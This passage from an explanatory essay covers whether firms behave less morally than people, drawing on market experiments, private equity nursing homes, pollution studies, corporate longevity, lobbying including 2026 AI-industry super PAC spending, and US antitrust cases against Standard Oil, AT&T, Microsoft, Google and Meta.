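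Falk and Szech found no such effect when people traded a shop voucher instead of a mouse's life. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Szech explained that people selling something morally neutral have no guilt to share and nothing to excuse.

But the people in the market had ten chances to trade, while those who decided alone had one. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested the effects of the market and of repetition separately, with 666 students in Zurich. Participants could take some money for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in a market and others did not, and within each group some chose once and others ten times. The table shows the share who would take 10 francs or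 less and forgo the donation.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues found almost no effect of the market in a single round, and the gap after ten rounds was small enough to be chance. Repetition raised the share of people who were willing, but partly because of how both teams counted. They used each person's lowest price in any round, so someone who refused nine times and gave in once counted as willing. Using each person's middle price instead lowers the ten-round figure to about 57 percent, with or without a market. That is still well above 41 percent, perhaps because people who expect another chance to do good feel freer to be selfish now.

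For an organisation, even the crude count may be the relevant one, because a plant manager who decides every week whether to delay a safety inspection could cause an accident by giving in just once.

The broadest test of whether competition makes people behave less morally found a small effect. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design their own experiments on the question, and ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. This means a typical person under competition behaved worse than roughly 53 percent of the people who were not competing, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in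 about three designs out of ten.

Competition by itself probably has little effect on most people's morals. The larger effects come from particular arrangements, such as those in which one person's refusal would not change the outcome. Huber and colleagues did not test what happens when a company can choose among applicants and promote the least scrupulous. Such selection might matter more than any change in the average person.

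### A target that moves

Satiation seems even less likely than conscience to carry over into a firm. Someone with $50 million hardly notices another $10,000, but in a company's accounts the last $10,000 counts for as much as the first. A shareholder who has enough money can sell to someone who wants more, without anyone telling the company to stop seeking profit.

Managers often base each year's target on the previous year's result, so meeting one target leads to a higher one. A sales team that must increase sales by 5 percent a year has to double them in about 14 years. Staff may already have earned all they want, but they still have to meet the next target to keep their jobs.

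The American bank Wells Fargo urged branch staff to sell each household eight products, such as current accounts and credit cards. According to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, some managers called their sales plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised, mainly to meet the targets, and many customers had no use for the extra accounts. The bank fired about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices.

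Targets that rise or reset can make people hold back. Soviet factory managers knew that planners would demand more next year if they produced more this year, so they often produced well below capacity. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A salesperson who has met this month's quota may likewise delay a sale until next month. The firm still never has enough, but its staff have a reason to slow it down.

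### When owners want profit more

Participants in laboratory experiments usually risk only a few euros, and their involvement ends with the session. To study larger stakes, researchers can compare real firms whose owners had stronger or weaker reasons to pursue profit.

Private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, so they have a stronger reason than most owners to cut costs quickly. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues studied what happened when these firms bought US nursing homes. Simply comparing death rates would mislead, because the homes tended to have healthier patients under private equity. Gupta and colleagues therefore used how close patients lived to a home owned by private equity. Living nearby makes patients more likely to go there, but should not otherwise affect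 their health.

On this comparison, going to one of these homes raised short-stay patients' risk of dying during the stay or within 90 days afterwards by about 11 percent. An earlier version of the study estimated about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, which makes the result more believable. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it would be wrong if distance were related to health in a way the study didn't adjust for.

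In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared greenhouse gas emissions from US companies between 2007 and 2016. Independent private companies were less likely to pollute and to incur environmental penalties than similar companies listed on a stock exchange. Private companies backed by private equity and similar investors were no cleaner than listed ones. An owner who runs a company for decades may care more about its neighbours, or may feel less pressure to cut costs.

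The evidence does not support blaming shareholders in general. Among listed companies, Shive and Forster found lower emissions where mutual funds owned more of the shares. The companies they compared may differ in ways they could not measure, so their results are weaker evidence of cause than the nursing home study.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) comes closer to an experiment. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than others, because some lower courts already applied a strict standard for holding parents liable. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent. The subsidiaries did not produce more, but they seem to have spent less on preventing pollution.

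The plants had the same neighbours after the ruling as before, and presumably much the same managers. If conscience had been the main reason for controlling pollution, changing who would pay for the cleanup should have made little difference. Emissions did rise, but by less than a tenth, so most of whatever had been limiting them stayed in place. That could have been conscience, other environmental laws, or equipment the plants had already installed.

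### Staff who refuse

People inside a firm can also act on conscience by exposing what it is doing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for catching such frauds.

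Employees who exposed fraud at their company usually suffered for it. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said the company had fired them, they had quit under pressure, or their duties had changed significantly. Money made people more willing to take the risk. Someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, and such frauds are common in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Many people may therefore have a conscience that objects to fraud but not act on it because they can't afford to lose their job.

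Whistleblowers don't catch everything, either. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. Several employees have probably seen something and kept quiet for every one who speaks up.

Refusal works better when staff act together and the firm would struggle to replace them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. The employees changed what their own company did for several years, but had much less effect on what the military could buy.

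### Is the corporation a psychopath?

Joel Bakan, a Canadian law professor, argued in *The Corporation* (2004) that companies have no conscience. He wrote that the law requires a company to put its own interests first, so it behaves like a psychopath, manipulating people, ignoring the harm it does them and feeling no remorse. Bakan went through the traits with Robert Hare, the psychologist who devised the standard checklist for psychopathy, and found a close match. Hare later objected, in *Snakes in Suits* (2006, with Paul Babiak), that the comparison judged all companies by a selection of bad ones, and that most companies in a random sample would not qualify as psychopathic.

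The legal part of Bakan's argument is too strong, since courts let directors be generous if they can name some long-run benefit to the company. The point about remorse proves little, because if List is right that organisations have no experiences, hospitals and charities don't feel remorse either.

Bakan's claim about conduct is easier to test, and the field studies count against it as a claim about all corporations. Most US nursing homes were already run for profit before private equity firms took an interest in them. If every profit-seeking company behaved like a psychopath, an owner keener on profit should not have made the homes so much more dangerous. Shive and Forster also found that independent private companies, which are corporations too, polluted less than listed ones. This finding gives some support to a narrower claim about large listed companies, which Bakan mainly had in mind.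 But large listed companies also employed the whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues studied, many of whom lost their jobs for objecting.

Most companies differ from a psychopath in that people with working consciences still make the decisions. But a company needs only some of these people to agree, and it can often replace the rest.

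## Do firms accumulate wealth and influence more persistently than people?

Suppose a firm and a family each start with $100 million and earn 5 percent a year. If the firm reinvests everything, it has $432 million after thirty years. The family spends 2 percentage points of its return each year on houses, holidays and good schools, so its fortune grows at 3 percent, to $243 million. If two children then inherit equal parts, each gets $121 million. The firm now has over three and a half times as much as either heir, although the firm and the family earned the same return.

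But the firm also has to survive for thirty years. About half of listed companies disappear within ten years, and at that rate only one in eight is left after thirty. If every disappearance wiped out a firm's assets, the average firm in this example would have only $54 million, including the firms left with nothing. So the comparison depends heavily on how firms disappear and what happens to their assets.

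### How long firms last

The ten-year figure comes from *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which used the accounts of more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. Nearly 7,000 companies were still reporting at the end of the period, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gave a half-life of 7 years, which is too short because it ignores many of the longest-lived firms. Methods that accounted for them gave half-lives of 10 to 12 years.

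A listed company's risk of disappearing hardly changed with its age. A 50-year-old company was about as likely to disappear in the next year as a 10-year-old one, whereas an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Perpetual succession therefore seems to spare firms from ageing, but not from competitors, bad luck or takeovers, and most listed companies last less than a typical working life.

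Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of the firm deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8 percent. If only bankruptcies and liquidations destroyed a firm's assets, the average firm in the opening example would have $366 million after thirty years. Most of the other deaths were companies that left the stock exchange or stopped reporting for miscellaneous reasons. If those deaths also wiped out all the firms' assets, the average would be about $150 million. The family's $243 million lies between these two figures, so firms' advantage in compounding is less certain than it first looks.

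A merger also differs from an inheritance in who receives the assets. A shipowner's daughter may prefer to paint, and sell the ships to pay for it. When one shipping company buys another, the ships pass to an organisation that is also trying to make a profit. The acquired company no longer decides anything, but the buyer still uses its assets for much the same purpose.

### The giants of 1912

The largest companies last much longer than the average listed one. In *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX*, the economic historian Leslie Hannah (1996) followed the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912 until 1995. Because the companies were chosen by their size in 1912, the study included those that later failed. After 83 years, 52 were still independent. With a half-life of ten years, probably none would have been. Some of this difference arises because Hannah counted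 the main successor of a broken-up company as a survivor. But size probably helps too, since Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they first appeared in the data tended to last longer.

Only 21 of the giant companies of 1912 were still among the world's 100 largest, and 29 had gone through some form of liquidation, dissolution or bankruptcy. Hannah (1997), in *Marshall's 'trees' and the global 'forest'*, adjusted each company's market value for the rise in US share prices, so that a company that had kept pace with the stock market scored 1. The median score was 0.4, which means the typical company fell far behind the market. The group as a whole still slightly outgrew the market, with an average score between 1.1 and 1.4 depending on the method, because a few companies did extremely well. Procter & Gamble and the descendants of Burmah, an oil company, grew eight-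 or ninefold.

US Steel was the largest of them. By the late 1990s it was worth less than a twentieth as much as General Electric, which had become the largest. The economist Kay points out in *Size and Scale* that great corporations rarely go bust. They usually decline for a long time until a healthier company buys them, as Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in 2025.

A shrinking company may still be maximising profit. If it dominates its market, it can charge high prices and let rivals gradually take its customers, which may earn its owners more than a price war would. The economist George Stigler suggested in 1965 that US Steel had done this. Hannah doubted that it explained many of the other declines. Most of the declining giants made poor profits, and desperate managers used those profits to prop up the business instead of paying them out to shareholders.

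### Who made the gains?

Shareholders' gains were even more uneven. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) compared what shareholders earned from 29,081 companies listed in the United States between 1926 and 2025 with what the same money would have earned in Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government. Shareholders as a whole came out $91 trillion ahead, but 59 percent of the companies left them worse off than Treasury bills would have. Just 46 companies accounted for half of the net gain. The five that contributed most were Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, none of which was on the stock market before 1980. The largest gains therefore came mainly from newer firms rather than from those that had been compounding for a century.

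Returns at a few old firms did compound for that long. A dollar invested in 1926 in Altria, the American tobacco company once called Philip Morris, would have grown at 16.5 percent a year to about $4.4 million. A dollar in Vulcan Materials, which sells crushed stone, would have grown at 14 percent a year to about $500,000. The difference of 2.5 percentage points a year made the Altria investment worth nearly nine times as much.

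However, these sums assume that the investor reinvested every dividend. Altria did not grow four-million-fold, because it paid out much of its profit to shareholders, who spent some of it. Large US companies now pay out most of their profits through dividends and share buybacks. The firm in the opening example is therefore unusual in keeping all its profits, and human spending slows the growth of real firms as well as family fortunes.

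### Where do family fortunes go?

In a foreword for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, Laurence Siegel wonders why one never hears of families that became enormously rich by holding shares for generations. After inflation, a dollar invested in US shares in 1871 would have grown to more than $20,000 by 2025, a return of about 6.6 percent a year. Modest spending can explain much of the puzzle. If a family had spent 4 percentage points of that return each year, it would have had only about $55 for every original dollar. After five generations with two children each, 32 heirs would have had less than $2 apiece.

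The investment writers Arnott and Bernstein (2015) add taxes, charitable gifts and bad investments to the list of ways families lose their wealth. *Piketty Is Wrong* (2015), an article on the same research, estimates that the descendants of the very rich typically halve their inheritance every twenty years or less, relative to the growth of national income per person. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt was the richest man in the world when he died in 1877. According to Bernstein and Arnott, none of the 120 heirs who gathered at Vanderbilt University in 1973 was a millionaire.

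Rich individuals also lose their rank faster than giant companies do. McBride, in *Thomas Piketty's False Depiction of Wealth in America*, found that 327 of the 400 people on *Forbes* magazine's 1987 list of the richest Americans had since dropped off. That left 18 percent after about a quarter of a century, whereas 21 percent of Hannah's companies were still in the top 100 after 83 years. The comparison is rough, because people can leave a rich list by dying or by giving money to their children, and someone who slips from 390th place to 410th is still rich.

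The very rich may also hold on to inherited money better than the Vanderbilts did. Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, used Swedish administrative records to follow heirs. The average heir used up the inheritance within a decade, but wealthy heirs kept theirs intact. They earned higher returns on what they inherited, and did not spend less or work more than other heirs. A decade is too short to show what happens to grandchildren, but some families have found ways to protect a fortune from later heirs. The Wallenbergs, also in Sweden, control their industrial holdings largely through foundations. No heir can spend or divide a foundation's assets, which gives the family's fortune some of the legal advantages of a firm.

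### Big business lasts longer than most big businesses

Large companies as a group own a greater share of corporate assets than ever, even though most of the giants of 1912 fell behind. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of US tax statistics to show that the largest 1 percent of corporations owned 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period.

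The tax authority published only the number of companies in each size band and their combined finances. Kwon and colleagues therefore had to estimate the top shares from the bands, but several methods and other historical records gave similar results. Because the data didn't name companies, they could not tell whether the same ones stayed at the top, though Hannah's evidence suggests that many did not.

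These figures also do not show that large companies have more power over their customers. If a supermarket chain opens branches in a hundred towns, national concentration rises, but shoppers in each town may have more choice. Profits as a share of sales showed no long-run trend. Hannah found at most a slight increase in concentration among the world's largest industrial companies between 1912 and 1995. Still, the American trend has worried many supporters of tougher antitrust enforcement.

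The corporate sector's share of the whole economy has changed much less. In the US national accounts, corporations have produced somewhat more than half of total output for most of the time since the Second World War. The main change has been in how that output is distributed among corporations.

Newcomers also account for much of the growing wealth of the richest people. Zheng (2019), in *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, followed the wealthiest US households from 1982 to 2018. Households new to this group accounted for about half of the rise in the group's share of wealth over short periods and more than 80 percent over longer ones.

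If firms show what happens when an agent never has enough, most such agents lose out to competitors that want the same thing rather than growing without limit. This may not be very reassuring to people outside the competition, because the winners still end up with most of the assets.

### Lobbying for better rules

A firm that is falling behind its rivals can ask the government for help. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler explained why this often works. Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and brings five manufacturers $100 million each. No household would hire a lobbyist to save $5, and few would learn that the tariff existed. Each manufacturer could spend millions of dollars defending it and still keep most of the gain. Politicians who support the tariff gain donors and lose few votes.

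Stigler concluded that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its products, or help keeping prices up. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938. But Congress began to deregulate the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, which suggests that an industry can lose control of its regulator or of the politicians above it.

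Companies lobby by paying people to meet legislators and officials, supply them with information, and suggest wording for laws. Federal law bars US corporations from giving money directly to candidates for Congress, but a company can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from its staff and passes them on to candidates. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) reports that business paid for 87 percent of US lobbying in 2019.

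Cowgill and colleagues studied whether companies lobby more after they merge. Their theory predicts that they will, and a simple example shows why. Suppose two firms make the same product. The keenest buyer would pay $12 more than the product costs to make, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1. In the standard model of such competition, each firm sells 4 units at $4 above cost, for a combined profit of $32. If they merge, they sell only 6 units in total, at $6 above cost, for a profit of $36.

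Now suppose a tariff on imports raises what buyers will pay for the product by $6. The two competing firms' joint profit rises by $40, to $72, while the merged firm's profit rises by $45, to $81. When firms compete, customers get part of what the firms would have gained from the tariff, so a merged firm has more reason to lobby for it.

Cowgill and colleagues matched US mergers between 1999 and 2017 with records of lobbying and PAC donations. They added together the merging companies' spending before the deal, so that combining two budgets would not look like an increase. After the average merger, lobbying spending was $70,000 to $180,000 higher per six-month period, or about 15 to 35 percent. The increase was larger when the companies were big or in the same industry. PAC donations rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and not all of the estimates were statistically significant.

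Companies that expect to need political help might be more likely to merge. Cowgill and colleagues therefore also used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to their own politics, and found similar results. They found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying before a merger to get it approved. An earlier study of whole industries, by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, found no strong link between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying, so the effect may be easier to see within companies than across industries.

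Once a company starts lobbying, it seldom stops. After setting up its own lobbying team, the average company lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining six-month periods. A rich donor, by contrast, may die or lose interest in politics.

### Why don't firms spend more on politics?

Companies give surprisingly little to political campaigns, given what governments can do for them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Campaigns for the 2000 federal elections cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion a year. Most of the campaign money came from individuals, and most corporate PACs gave candidates much less than the law allowed. If donations reliably bought valuable laws, profit-seeking companies should have kept giving more until extra donations were no longer profitable.

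Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that political donations probably buy little influence. They reviewed about 40 studies of how members of Congress vote, and three-quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect of donations or an effect opposite to what donors would want. They argued that most donors, like campaign volunteers, contribute because they care about politics and enjoy taking part.

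That explanation fits individual donors better than companies. A company may give little because its rivals would share the benefits of any favourable law, or because lobbying works better than donations. An industry may also rarely need to spend much if legislators believe it will spend heavily against anyone who opposes it. Studies of votes also miss bills that never reach a vote, and companies may have the most influence over those.

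AI companies and their investors spent more openly on the 2026 US midterm elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group wanted a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards, and Meta funded its own groups to influence state elections.

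These companies wanted different rules, so some of their money paid for opposing campaigns. That fits poorly with Stigler's picture of an industry united behind one policy. The sums were large for a campaign but small for the companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month, and its donation was about 0.005 percent of that.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress, as one of its first targets. Legislators in other states could see that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets too. If this deterred some of them, the money had an effect that would not appear in any record of donations or votes.

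## How do competition, the costs of size and antitrust limit firms?

Firms often stop growing because rivals copy what they sell or because managers lose control of an organisation that has become too large. They rarely stop because the people inside them are satisfied. Governments occasionally sue dominant firms, and a few of those lawsuits have ended in a break-up.

### Entry and imitation

High profits attract competitors. In the merger example, where the most any buyer would pay is $12 above cost, *n* equal firms would each sell 12/(*n* + 1) units at 12/(*n* + 1) dollars above cost. A single firm therefore earns $36, two earn $16 each, and four earn $5.76 each. Suppose that keeping a factory open costs each firm $5. A monopolist then makes a profit of $31, which attracts other firms. Once there are four, each makes a profit of 76 cents. A fifth would reduce earnings to $4 each, less than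 the factory costs, so it stays out.

Competition also lowers prices after a drug's patent expires. The US Food and Drug Administration found in 2019 that generics cost about 39 percent less than the original brand when one manufacturer sold them, and more than 95 percent less when six or more did.

Competition often reduces unusually high profits without eliminating them. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), the economist Dennis Mueller followed nearly 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Unusually high and low profits both moved towards the average, but not all the way, and the most profitable firms looked likely to remain more profitable than the rest.

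One reason is economies of scale. If the factory in the example costs $20 to keep open, the monopolist still makes a profit of $16. If a second firm entered, each firm would earn only $16 before that cost, less than the $20 each would need to keep its factory open. So nobody enters, and the monopolist keeps its profit without doing anything to defend it.

Network effects also protect firms. A messaging app is useful only if your friends have it, so a better app may fail because everyone is waiting for everyone else to switch. A firm can also be protected by controlling something scarce that its rivals need. De Beers controlled most of the world's supply of rough diamonds for much of the twentieth century, and lost that control only after large producers in Australia, Russia and Canada began selling more of their stones through other channels.

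Even a dominant firm can lose its position when a rival offers a better or different kind of product. Vaheesan (2026) recalls in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that people in the late 1990s could choose among AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and other search engines, and that Google displaced them with a cleaner page and better results. TikTok got around Facebook's network effects by showing people videos from strangers, so new users did not need any friends there.

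Competition restrains a firm mainly in ways that matter to its customers. Most people who live downwind of a steelworks don't buy steel, so a steelmaker that pays for cleaner chimneys raises its own costs without attracting buyers.

### Why one firm does not make everything

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why, if firms are useful, one big firm does not carry out all production. Buyers in a market bear the costs of finding suppliers, haggling and writing contracts. A carmaker that makes its own seats avoids those costs because it can tell its staff what to do. But each extra activity makes the firm harder to run, and its managers make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing from outside.

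Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) describes one way in which size makes firms less efficient. Managers pass instructions down and information up, and each step introduces small distortions because subordinates misunderstand or quietly do what suits them. If each layer of management carries out 90 percent of what the layer above intends, 81 percent of the original intent survives two layers and 59 percent survives five.

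Suppose a worker who did exactly what the top of the firm intended would produce $100 an hour, and each worker costs $62 an hour. If each layer carries out 90 percent of its instructions, a firm with four layers gets $65.61 an hour from each worker and makes a small profit. With five layers, it gets $59.05 and loses money on every worker. If each manager supervises five people, four layers allow 625 workers, and the firm cannot profitably grow beyond that. But if each layer carried out 95 percent of its instructions, the firm could have nine layers and almost two million workers. Including managers' pay would make both firms far smaller, but a modest gain in accuracy would still allow a much larger firm.

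Walmart employs about two million people, so large firms have evidently found ways to lose less control as they add layers of management. In the 1920s DuPont and General Motors split themselves into divisions with separate profit accounts. Head office could then judge a division by its results instead of sending detailed orders through every layer.

This raises a puzzle that Williamson later took up. A large firm could buy a thriving supplier, leave it alone, and intervene only when that would help. The combined firm should then never do worse than the two did separately, so nothing would limit how many suppliers it could buy. Williamson answered that head office cannot convincingly promise to leave the supplier alone. The supplier's managers know that head office can now change their budget or take credit for their profits, so they have less reason to work hard than when they owned the business.

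Better information technology can make firms larger or smaller, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Coase thought that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger by making distant staff easier to manage, but he noted that most inventions also make markets cheaper to use. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 large US companies. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. Fewer levels should mean less lost control, but Rajan and Wulf did not show that computers caused the change. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms tended to become smaller in industries that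 had invested heavily in information technology, with the largest effect after about two years. One likely reason is that computers made it easier to buy from outside suppliers.

Large corporations' share of American assets began rising decades before firms had computers, so the rise does not settle whether technology has raised the limit on firms' size. It probably has for firms such as supermarket chains, which can now track stock in thousands of shops. Other firms have used technology to become very valuable without becoming especially large employers. Apple, for example, designs its phones but pays other companies to assemble them.

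### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law is meant to protect competition, but it allows firms to grow very large. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing between rivals, and forbids monopolising a market or trying to. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

Simply having a monopoly is legal in the United States. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel, saying that the law does not make mere size an offence. In a 1966 case against Grinnell, an alarm company, the Court said the government must prove that a firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power deliberately by some means other than a better product, business skill or luck.

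European Union law similarly allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position. It covers more kinds of conduct than American law, including charging unfairly high prices, which a lawful American monopolist may do. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has also imposed permanent duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Regulators do not have to prove an abuse first, so size brings extra obligations here, though it is still not an offence.

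### From Standard Oil to Microsoft

The table compares the main American cases. The last column gives the time from the government's lawsuit to the ruling or settlement that decided what the firm had to do, not counting later appeals.

| Case | What the government alleged | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil (1911) | It used secret railway rebates, local price wars and takeovers to eliminate rival refiners | Break-up into 34 companies | 4½ years |
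| AT&T (1982) | It used its local telephone lines to shut out rivals in long-distance calls and equipment | Sale of the local networks, under a settlement | 7 years |
| Microsoft (2001) | It used restrictive contracts and software design to suppress a rival web browser | Limits on its conduct, under a settlement | 3½ years |
| Google search (2025) | It paid to be the exclusive default search engine on phones and browsers | Limits on contracts, and data sharing with rivals | 5 years |
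| Meta (2025) | It bought Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate competition | Government lost | 5 years |
| Google advertising technology (2026) | It tied two of its advertising products together | Duties to work with rivals' products | 3½ years |

At its height, Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil. Its share had already fallen to roughly two-thirds by the time it was broken up in 1911, as new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere supported new competitors. The companies created by the break-up had the same shareholders and at first mostly kept to their own regions, so competition between them developed slowly. Their share prices rose sharply, making Standard Oil's founder, John D. Rockefeller, even richer. Two of the largest successor companies, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

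The AT&T settlement had clearer effects. In 1984, AT&T gave up about three-quarters of its assets, which became seven regional telephone companies. Those companies had to connect customers to any long-distance carrier, and AT&T's share of long-distance calls fell from more than 80 percent to roughly half by the late 1990s. But several of the regional companies later merged, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

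An earlier antitrust case left AT&T in one piece. In 1956 the company settled the lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other companies, especially young and small ones, then built on those patents much more. This increase did not occur in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still shut them out.

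A trial judge ordered Microsoft broken up in 2000. An appeals court overturned the order a year later but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. The settlement that followed barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to share technical information with developers. Netscape, whose browser had prompted the case, never recovered. Windows remained dominant on personal computers, but Microsoft failed to extend that dominance to web search or phones. Some people think the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush Google when Google was small, while others think Google and the smartphone would have succeeded anyway.

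### Google, Meta and Amazon

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. A phone has only one default search engine, and most people never change it. Google paid more than $26 billion a year for exclusive deals to be that default, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The users it gained gave it both data that improved its results and advertising revenue that helped pay for the next deal. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's reply that companies such as Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it was the best product.

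The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser. Judge Mehta refused in September 2025 but banned exclusive deals. Digiday's *Google won't have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial* reports that Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results. The order lasts six years and still lets Google pay for default positions. Mehta reasoned that banning these payments could badly hurt the companies that receive them, and that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

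Both sides have appealed. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Mehta never properly decided whether competition could recover without a ban on payments. State governments add that, without a ban, Google can use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy the next round of defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October 2026 the two sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

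The other Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers use an ad server to manage their space, and an ad exchange auctions that space to advertisers. Google owns leading products of both kinds, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally tied them together. The government asked the court to make Google sell the exchange and, if necessary, the ad server. In September 2026 Brinkema rejected a sale as "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead make its products work with competitors' products and stop its advertiser tool from favouring its own exchange.

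If Google sold the exchange, it would no longer gain from steering business there. Under the court's order it still gains, so a monitor has to detect any steering. Government lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways that would be very hard to detect, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that they also presented evidence that when Google dropped a policy its customers disliked, it repeatedly found a new way to favour itself. Judge Brinkema gave this evidence little weight and thought a sale too complex, especially without a committed buyer. The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless described the order as substantial relief and noted that the judge had accepted ending a monopoly as a proper aim of such a case.

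Google is appealing the ruling that it broke the law. Publishers suing it in New York have asked the judge there not to postpone their trial during the appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Damages from private lawsuits like theirs could cost Google more than the changes Brinkema ordered.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, won its case outright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its past power. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, quotes the judge as saying that today's Facebook and Instagram "bear little resemblance" to the versions of the 2010s.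 People now used them mostly to watch videos from strangers, which put Meta in competition with TikTok and YouTube.

The FTC has appealed, arguing that Boasberg should have judged Meta's power at the time of the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The date matters when a case takes five years, because under Boasberg's rule a firm can hold a monopoly for most of a decade and escape liability if a strong competitor appears before the judge decides. But breaking up a firm that already faces strong competition may do customers little good. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) announced a brief supporting Meta.

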